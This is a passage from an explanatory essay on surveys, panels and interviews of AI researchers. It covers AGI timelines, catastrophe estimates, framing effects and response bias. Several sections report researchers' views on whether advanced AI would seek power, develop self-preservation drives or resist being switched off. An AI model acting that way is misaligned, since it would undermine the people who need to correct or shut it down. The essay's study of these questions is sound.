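In 2016, respondents who thought work on the problem was less valuable than other research outnumbered those who thought it more valuable by more than seven to one. By 2023 the two groups were almost exactly the same size. The usual summary of the 2023 answers, that researchers thought the problem important but not more valuable to work on than others, misses this shift because it could also describe the 2016 answers.

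The survey's fourth round took place in 2024. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, dated 31 October 2025, that the results were "coming soon". They do not appear to have come out since, so the latest figures in this series predate most of the progress that led to the models of 2026.

### Where researchers agree and where they split

Many researchers in the 2023 survey both expected AI to do more good than harm and thought it could destroy humanity, views that the BBC had assigned to separate groups in 2017. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

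The researchers were much more divided about how fast AI should improve. Grace and colleagues asked 675 people which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Five percent chose "much slower", 30 percent "somewhat slower", 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent "somewhat faster" and 16 percent "much faster". So about 35 percent favored slower progress and 38 percent favored faster progress.

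Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That removed one of the usual arguments against slowing down, which Musk put to the governors, that whoever slows down loses to a competitor. Researchers still split almost evenly. But their answers don't show each side's reasons. Someone might prefer slower progress because they fear extinction, or because they want truck drivers to have time to find other work.

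The survey also found no agreement on the intelligence explosion that Chollet and Yudkowsky had argued about. Respondents read a short version of the argument, in which AI takes over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29 percent thought the argument was probably right and 50 percent thought it was probably wrong. In 2023, the figures were 29 and 47 percent. The deep-learning boom of those seven years led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but it barely changed their views on whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

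Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, "take actions to attain power." LeCun and Russell had disagreed about whether machines would seek power, and the typical respondent was closer to LeCun, though opinions varied widely and did not form two clear sides.

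Researchers agreed more about the harm that people might deliberately do with AI. Of eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Next came the manipulation of public opinion, at 79 percent, followed by dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, both at 73 percent.

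Crawford's worry, that biased AI would make injustice worse, ranked sixth by extreme concern, and Russell's, that a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe because its goals were wrong, ranked seventh. These two worries had competed for attention since 2016, but respondents were more concerned about other risks. The ranking is hard to interpret because "concern" can mean that something is likely, that it would be terrible, or both. A person who thinks deepfakes are certain and extinction is improbable could rank deepfakes higher and still think extinction is the more important problem.

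Fifty-five percent of respondents also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. That may sound like Etzioni's view, but 70 percent of those who answered the question about safety research wanted it to have more priority. The two opinions are compatible, because a researcher can think the public fears the wrong risks and still want more work on others.

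### A panel that answers every month

The AI Impacts surveys question thousands of researchers once, for about 16 minutes. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has instead asked the same people new questions every month. It plans to run this project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, in which panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their answers.

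The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are therefore a different group from the authors AI Impacts surveyed, and the largest group among them, the policy specialists, does not do AI research.

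This would matter a great deal if economists were sceptics and people at AI companies enthusiasts, as many assume, but the institute found little sign of that. Of its 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance. A test can miss slight differences between groups of this size, but profession clearly explains little of the disagreement on the panel.

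The experts still disagreed. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The most confident quarter gave at least 81 percent, and the least confident quarter gave 30 percent or less. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in all the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed with each other, they would still consider a wide range of outcomes possible.

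One of the panel's first results was widely misread, at first even by the institute. The experts' average figure for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a probability. But the experts had been asked to estimate what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best described what had happened. An expert who was certain that the result would be ambiguous and split the panel could sensibly answer 23 percent without meaning that the scenario had a 23 percent chance of happening. A blogger called titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

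### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth round, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

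The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median date they gave was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misstate the result. Multiplying the median answers to the two questions gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, with the chance reaching 50 percent in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

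The panel therefore looks more cautious than the researchers of 2023, who gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet in most respects and the panelists had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. HLMI must be able to lay bricks and fold laundry, and must be cheaper than a person at everything, while LEAP's AGI need not do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person. One possible reason for the panel's later date is that LEAP's AGI must be on sale and most of the panel must recognise it, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings about imminent superintelligence from the heads of AI companies.

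The eighth round was also the first to repeat an earlier question, which asked how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Over nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

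This is better evidence of changing minds than the AI Impacts dates are, because the same people answered both times. The change was small, with about three-quarters of the participants staying within one point of their earlier answer. Another 15 percent rose by more than a point, and 11 percent fell by more than a point. The institute had not repeated a question about the date of AGI, so these results don't show whether the panel expects it sooner than it did in 2025.

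### Catastrophe and benefit in the same forecast

In the ninth round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast disasters separately under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is still a capable assistant and no more. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

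| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods, and by about twelve before 2030. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total risk of such a catastrophe to AI, more than to nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes combined. In the slow case, AI's share was about 30 percent.

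Combining these into a single estimate of the danger would require knowing how likely the panel thinks each case is. The 23 percent figure for rapid progress does not provide this, because it is not a probability.

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting, much as Brooks and Yudkowsky had in 2017. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause such a disaster by 2050, meaning an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters put the chance at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent. The experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

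In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about benefits, using the same method. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. American life expectancy would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Rapid progress would also raise growth in rich countries to 5 percent a year by 2050, more than double the recent rate, but would benefit poor countries much less.

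The typical expert on the panel accepts much of what both Zuckerberg and Musk said in 2017. That expert expects AI to save the most lives in the same future in which it is most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Few panelists expected AI to make people happier. In the Gallup World Poll, people rated their lives at an average of 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most groups on the panel expected about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI improved.

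## Why do surveys of the same profession seem to contradict one another?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome like human extinction. The following summer, a team at University College London asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and roughly 3 percent named existential risk. The first result makes the profession look much more worried than the second, though the surveys were less than a year apart.

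In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the UCL survey. They collected papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI sections of arXiv, a website where researchers share their work. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 randomly chosen authors, offering no payment. They analysed 4,260 responses, about three-quarters of them from people who worked in universities or research organisations.

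One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written answers. The team first tried to sort them with software, which didn't help. One researcher then grouped a tenth of the answers to draft a list of categories. The team refined the list and sorted all the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
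| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and presented this as a corrective to the AI safety community's interest in speculative dangers. Karanam stated the conclusion in the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

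People who name one harm as their greatest worry may still be concerned about others. Only 4.5 percent named bias, the problem Crawford had wanted people to discuss instead of superintelligence, but that doesn't mean the other 95.5 percent are unconcerned about it. Tech Brew (2025) reports that when the same respondents chose from a list of possible harms, 77 percent picked misinformation, almost nine times the share who named it as their greatest worry.

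The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team defined its categories. The team put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category, which held 1 percent of the answers, although the AI Impacts questions group permanent disempowerment with extinction. Adding the categories for disempowerment, alignment, advanced AI and general safety to existential risk gives 12 percent, more than any single row of the table. This is an upper limit, because some answers belong to several categories and some have little to do with catastrophe. For example, one person in the "advanced AI" category only called AGI the most interesting worry.

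Merging categories also raises the totals for other worries. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers would have written more often about what people do with AI than about AI escaping control, no matter how the team had defined the categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

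### A hundred researchers who give both answers

Both surveys could be right about the same people. Imagine 100 researchers who answer both questions as follows.

| Researchers (all numbers invented) | Chance of an outcome like extinction | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1% | Hype, bias or jobs |
| 20 | 5% | Misinformation |
| 35 | 10% | Criminals using AI |
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |

The median chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. Of the 100 people, 58 give at least 5 percent and 38 give at least 10, the same shares as in the 2023 AI Impacts question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Only three name extinction as their greatest worry. A newspaper could accurately report either that most researchers see a real risk of catastrophe or that 97 percent worry more about something other than extinction.

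The answers from the 35 people in the third row are a little strange, though. They see a one-in-ten chance of something like the end of humanity, but they worry more about criminals. If they worried in proportion to expected deaths, they would all name extinction. They may worry most about harm that is likely and close, or the 10 percent may have been a quick guess that never affected how they think about AI. If the second is true, the AI Impacts figures are much less informative, and neither survey can rule it out.

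Respondents' concerns also varied with their expectations about AGI. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Existential risk or alignment worried 5 percent of those who agreed and 1 percent of those who disagreed, while hype worried 2 percent and 10 percent respectively. Respondents had to supply their own definition of AGI, and the question gave no date, so someone who expected it in the year 3000 could agree.

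### How wording changes the answer

The largest contradiction appears within a single survey. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and others when machines could do every occupation (full automation of labor). The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

Those dates should be close together, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because full automation also requires economic deployment, which would naturally take longer. But the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so both dates are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

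This looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention two differences. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may have made full automation seem further away.

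The researchers also asked about dates in two ways. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and gave years, for example the number of years until HLMI had a 50 percent chance of existing. The other half saw fixed years and gave probabilities, such as the chance of HLMI within 20 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any processing.

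| Machines could do | Years until the chance is 50% | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

If the wording made no difference, the last figure in the top row would be about 50 percent, because the median respondent in the other group gave an even chance within 20 years. When Grace and colleagues combined the full answers, the forecast for HLMI was 17 years away among people shown fixed probabilities and 34 years away among people shown fixed years.

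A writer can therefore choose a date to suit an argument. Adamczewski found that people had reported the 2047 date far more widely than the 2116 one, and recommended combining the two questions. The combined forecast, which also takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of averaging them, reaches a 50 percent chance in 2073. Even that date leaves out most of the disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave chances between 1 and 60 percent that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048.

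The shift towards earlier dates is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts used nearly the same wording in each survey. Even the 34-year forecast from 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year forecast from 2022.

Answers about catastrophe varied less. Grace and colleagues asked about it in four ways and got medians of 5 or 10 percent. The share of people who gave at least a 10 percent chance ranged from 38 to 51 percent. But all four questions asked for a percentage, and a different format might have produced much lower numbers. Another research team told college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell almost a millionfold.

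AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made the same mistake. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would probably type 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents gave 10 percent or more. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to doubt that "5 percent" meant "practically zero", but AI Impacts could test the idea by giving some AI researchers the other format.

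### Whom did they ask?

Surveys of AI researchers also differ in whom they count. In 2022, a survey of people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, asked whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed. About 5 percent of the target population took part, or 327 of 6,323 people.

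Whether language researchers were less worried than the AI Impacts respondents depends on what they meant by "plausible". If they meant a chance of at least 10 percent, the 36 percent who called a catastrophe plausible nearly match the 38 percent of AI Impacts respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance in 2023. If they meant at least 5 percent, the comparable AI Impacts figure is 58 percent, and the language researchers seem much less worried. Their question also covered only decisions made by AI, so it may have excluded a catastrophe caused by a terrorist who used AI to design a virus.

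Selection had a much clearer effect in a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, taken before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Nobody gave less than 5 percent. The median answer to an earlier AI Impacts question about almost the same outcome within 100 years was 5 percent.

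The wording was so similar that it can't explain much of that difference. AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys, which may have raised some estimates. But people who think AI is harmless rarely choose to work on AI safety, so the median estimate at a meeting of safety leaders is bound to be high. The organisers acknowledged this in their account of the results. The 25 percent figure is useful for understanding the safety community, but it is very poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

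The leaders were also estimating different things. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survived. The AI Impacts survey has the same problem. Nobody knows how much of its 5 percent figure refers to literal extinction, and AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main weaknesses.

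### Who answered?

About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the results on an online forum, a reader called lilly objected that the response rate was too low. The reader said that researchers who were unconcerned about AI might have ignored the invitation, and that some leading medical journals want response rates of at least 60 percent.

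A low response rate biases a survey when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias. If the 15 percent who answered had the same opinions as the other 85 percent, the low response rate would not distort the results.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that it was implausible for the bias to have doubled the share of worried respondents. Roughly 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome like extinction. For the true share to be only 20 percent, worried researchers would have to be nearly three times as likely to answer as everyone else. The largest differences in response rates between groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5 to 1. A difference of that size would reduce the 40 percent to about 31 percent.

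The median of 5 percent is more sensitive to who chose to respond. According to AI Impacts, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be only about half, and any larger bias would push the median below 5 percent. So it is reasonable to doubt that the typical AI researcher would say 5 percent, but much harder to doubt that a large minority would say 10 percent or more.

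Grace has answered the complaint about response rates in several ways:

- **The rate is normal.** An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but rates of around 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Offering $100 in an earlier round did not get more people to answer.
- **The invitation was vague.** It described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end.
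- **Newcomers to the subject gave the same median.** Among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5 percent.

The last reply is the best one. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about the topic is unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, so activists did not produce the 5 percent figure. But the comparison leaves out sceptics who deleted the invitation because they thought any survey about the future of AI was a waste of time. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Only twelve answered, and two of them included objections to the likely consequences of such research.

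Grace's reply also creates a problem, because if the median comes largely from people who have barely considered the question, it is a first impression. Christiano thought this complicated the results much more than non-response did. People who have thought about the question longer do not give lower numbers, so the 5 percent isn't simply a mistake made by people new to it. But that may be because people who are already worried spend more time thinking about the risk.

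The UCL survey is more exposed to this criticism. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which appears to count everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 percent finished it, and the analysis used responses from 4.3 percent. They accept that some self-selection is likely. Still, only a very large bias would overturn their main result. If people whose greatest worry was existential risk had been a third as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 10 percent, still a small minority.

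### When the report changes the result

Careless reporting can make a survey misleading even when its question is clear. News stories in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out that the question also covered human disempowerment, and they treated the median answer as a consensus.

The error about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 23 percent figure was harder to spot because the chance of rapid progress sounds much like the share of panelists who will choose "rapid progress" in 2030.

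The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose an outcome can differ from the chance the expert gives that outcome. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 16 percent chance. The expert expects 90 percent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't, because some people will be more impressed than others. The expected share is 16 percent of 90 plus 84 percent of 10, or about 23 percent, so the expert should answer 23 percent when asked to predict the panel's choice.

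The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, had a sensible reason for asking such an awkward question. It wants to score the forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. However, at least one participant admitted reading the question as a request for a probability, and others may have done the same. Even with the report corrected, the institute cannot tell which question each person was answering. In 2026 it asked panelists when they expected rapid progress.

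### Do the questions assume the danger?

Some researchers object to the AI Impacts questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

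This is a fair criticism of the question about extremely bad outcomes. A researcher who thinks HLMI will probably never exist might put the chance of extinction at 10 percent if it did, and so believe the actual risk is much lower. But the assumption can't have produced the result, because AI Impacts also asked three questions about extinction or disempowerment that did not assume HLMI, and their medians were 5, 5 and 10 percent.

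Dietterich also objects that asking about extinction puts it into people's heads. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents answered questions about ordinary risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before anything mentioned extinction. That reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the later questions still named extinction and asked for a number. The UCL team mentioned no particular danger in its open question, and few people brought up extinction. Dietterich's objection therefore holds against using the AI Impacts figures to show that researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it is much weaker against the claim that many of them think it possible.

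UCL's open question wasn't neutral either, since its wording implied that everyone had a worry. About 1.4 percent of those who answered said that nothing worried them.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. One of the four versions did specify that people would be unable to control advanced AI, and it had the highest median answer. But it did not describe what the AI could do or when, so two people who both wrote 10 percent may have been imagining different events.

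Others suspected the survey's funders. AI Impacts has received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, including some that also paid for campaigns about existential risk. Grace replied that money for such surveys was easy to find, so there was little reason to please any funder, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. The suspicion is a good reason to check the questions and data, which AI Impacts has published, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with them.

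Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at the company Hugging Face, thought the survey over-represented people with fewer emails to answer, and pointed out that it left out conferences devoted to AI ethics. She was right about who answers, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to opinions about extreme outcomes. Her concern about the conferences remains, because nobody knows how the missing ethics researchers would have answered.

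Dietterich's most serious objection is that few respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace largely accepts this, but argues that the survey still disproved the earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. She also thinks governments should hear researchers' guesses, because they have to make decisions about AI whether or not anyone can forecast it well. Dietterich wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit carefully. AI Impacts also recommends more dedicated analysis, and warns against relying on the exact numbers.

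## What do interviews and structured debates show about the causes of disagreement?

Surveys can show how far apart researchers are, but seldom why, because respondents don't have to explain their answers. Interviewers can ask for explanations, and the organisers of a structured debate can also find out whether opponents still disagree after weeks of listening to each other.

### Ford's famous researchers

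Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) is a book of interviews with 23 prominent people in AI, recorded between February and August 2018. Russell, Bostrom, Hassabis, LeCun, Ng, Brooks and Etzioni took part.

Ford asked each of them for the year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. Five declined to guess. Of the 18 who answered, Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks the latest, 2200. The mean was 2099 and the median 2093, about three decades later than the combined forecast in the AI Impacts survey of 2016. These researchers were all eminent, and they still disagreed widely. Their dates don't look carefully calculated, since 13 of the 18 were a whole number of decades away, such as 50, 100 or 150 years.

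Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) quotes Ford's conclusion: "This is an unsettled field. It's not like physics." Yet the people Ford interviewed largely agreed about the next step. Few expected deep learning to reach human-level intelligence by itself, and many wanted machines to learn as a child does, by exploring the world without labels. LeCun told Ford that this was the first mountain to climb, that it would probably take about ten years, and that nobody knew how many more mountains were behind it. He thought AGI might take 50 years or 100. Researchers who agree about the next step can still differ by a century on when AGI will arrive, because the date depends mainly on later problems that they can't yet foresee.

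The interviewees also disagreed about how hard it would be to control such a machine. When Ford raised Bostrom's argument, LeCun found it unrealistic that people clever enough to build AGI would then tell it to make as many paper clips as possible. He compared the worry to fretting about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the engine, which he considered by far the harder problem. If Bostrom was right that a capable machine would resist correction, controlling it could be harder than building it, but nobody in 2018 could measure the difficulty of either.

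Ford chose people for their prominence, and seven of the 23 had worked for Google or its parent company. He included Bostrom to make sure the case for worrying was properly presented. So the book is useful for understanding the arguments, but it can't show how many researchers accepted them.

### An hour with an ordinary researcher

In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for about 40 to 60 minutes each to find out what causes the disagreement. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The results are on a website called *Interviews*.

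Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point in the interview that people would eventually build AGI, which Gates described loosely as AI able to replace all current human jobs. Of these, 32 percent expected it within 50 years and 40 percent in 50 to 200 years.

Gates then asked them to imagine an AI running a company, with instructions to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates asked whether they accepted that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 must have said both. Many researchers were evidently making up their minds as they talked, which is easy to miss in a survey that records one answer from each person.

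Some of those who rejected the argument thought engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would reveal faults before release. Others said that designers would choose better goals, that alignment didn't have to be perfect, or that people don't share one another's goals either and society copes. Most of these are reasons to expect that, although a machine will sometimes have the wrong goal, someone will catch the mistake in time or it won't be very harmful.

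Gates's interviewees were similarly split on whether such systems would try to avoid being switched off. Those who doubted it again expected designers to choose goals that avoided the problem, or people or other AI systems to supervise the machine. Seventeen interviewees said they were more worried about people misusing AI than about machines with the wrong goals.

Researchers who thought AGI would never happen were also less likely to accept the alignment argument. But nine of the 30 people who said "never" also gave a date for AGI in the same interview, so the belief was not always firm.

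When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51 percent reported that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent that it had led them to do something new at work. These figures suggest that an hour's discussion can influence researchers, but they are hard to interpret because Gates hoped to interest more people in alignment and did not ask everyone the same questions, partly to avoid annoying those who disagreed. The study also had no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else for an hour.

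### Does learning about the danger make people worry?

Some advocates of AI safety think that researchers are sceptical mainly because they do not know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people who worked in AI or had studied it at graduate level. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

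Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table shows how many respondents agreed with each statement and the average answers of two groups on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

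| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

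The clusters are groups of opinions, not of people. Tall people tend to be heavier, but that doesn't mean everyone is either tall and heavy or short and light. Since 43 percent thought people overstated catastrophic risks and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements and would not fit neatly into either worldview.

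In Field's survey, safety researchers and academics differed only slightly about whether machines would try to preserve themselves, but a great deal about whether people could switch them off. LeCun and Russell argued mostly about the machine's motives. The survey answers suggest that researchers disagree more about whether human control would succeed, as they did in Gates's interviews, although the survey included only about ten safety researchers.

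Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea that machines with very different goals would seek things like survival. In the study's abstract, 21 percent is the share who had heard of the term, but in the detailed results it is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. So at least 37 percent had heard of it, but most respondents probably couldn't have explained it.

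Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstated catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Among respondents who knew another safety term, "scalable oversight", 15 percent believed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

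But the link could also arise because people who are already worried read more about the danger, or because safety researchers both know the vocabulary and are worried, even if learning the vocabulary doesn't affect anyone. Suppose a survey includes 90 ordinary researchers. Twenty know the term and 70 don't, and exactly half of each group thinks people overstate the risk. Suppose the survey also includes ten safety researchers, who all know the term and take the risk seriously.

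| All numbers invented | Know the term | Do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researchers who think people overstate the risk | 10 of 20 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| Safety researchers who think so | 0 of 10 | none in this group |
| Everyone who thinks so | 10 of 30 (33%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 17 percentage points, even though knowing the term made no difference to any ordinary researcher. This is a realistic possibility for Field's survey, because most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

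The same flawed reasoning could also support the opposite conclusion. Field found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that worry comes from not understanding how AI works.

Field ran an experiment, which is a better test. Respondents were randomly assigned a short passage to read and gave their opinions before and after. The passage was Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 for each of the four passages, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches people much less than studying the subject would.

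Gates's interviews give another reason to doubt that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains the disagreement. Of the 55 researchers who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment before. Those who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept the argument. LeCun had debated instrumental convergence with Russell at length and was still not worried.

### Four months of persuasion

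If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, people on opposite sides should move closer together when they have time and a reason to explain themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded both good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

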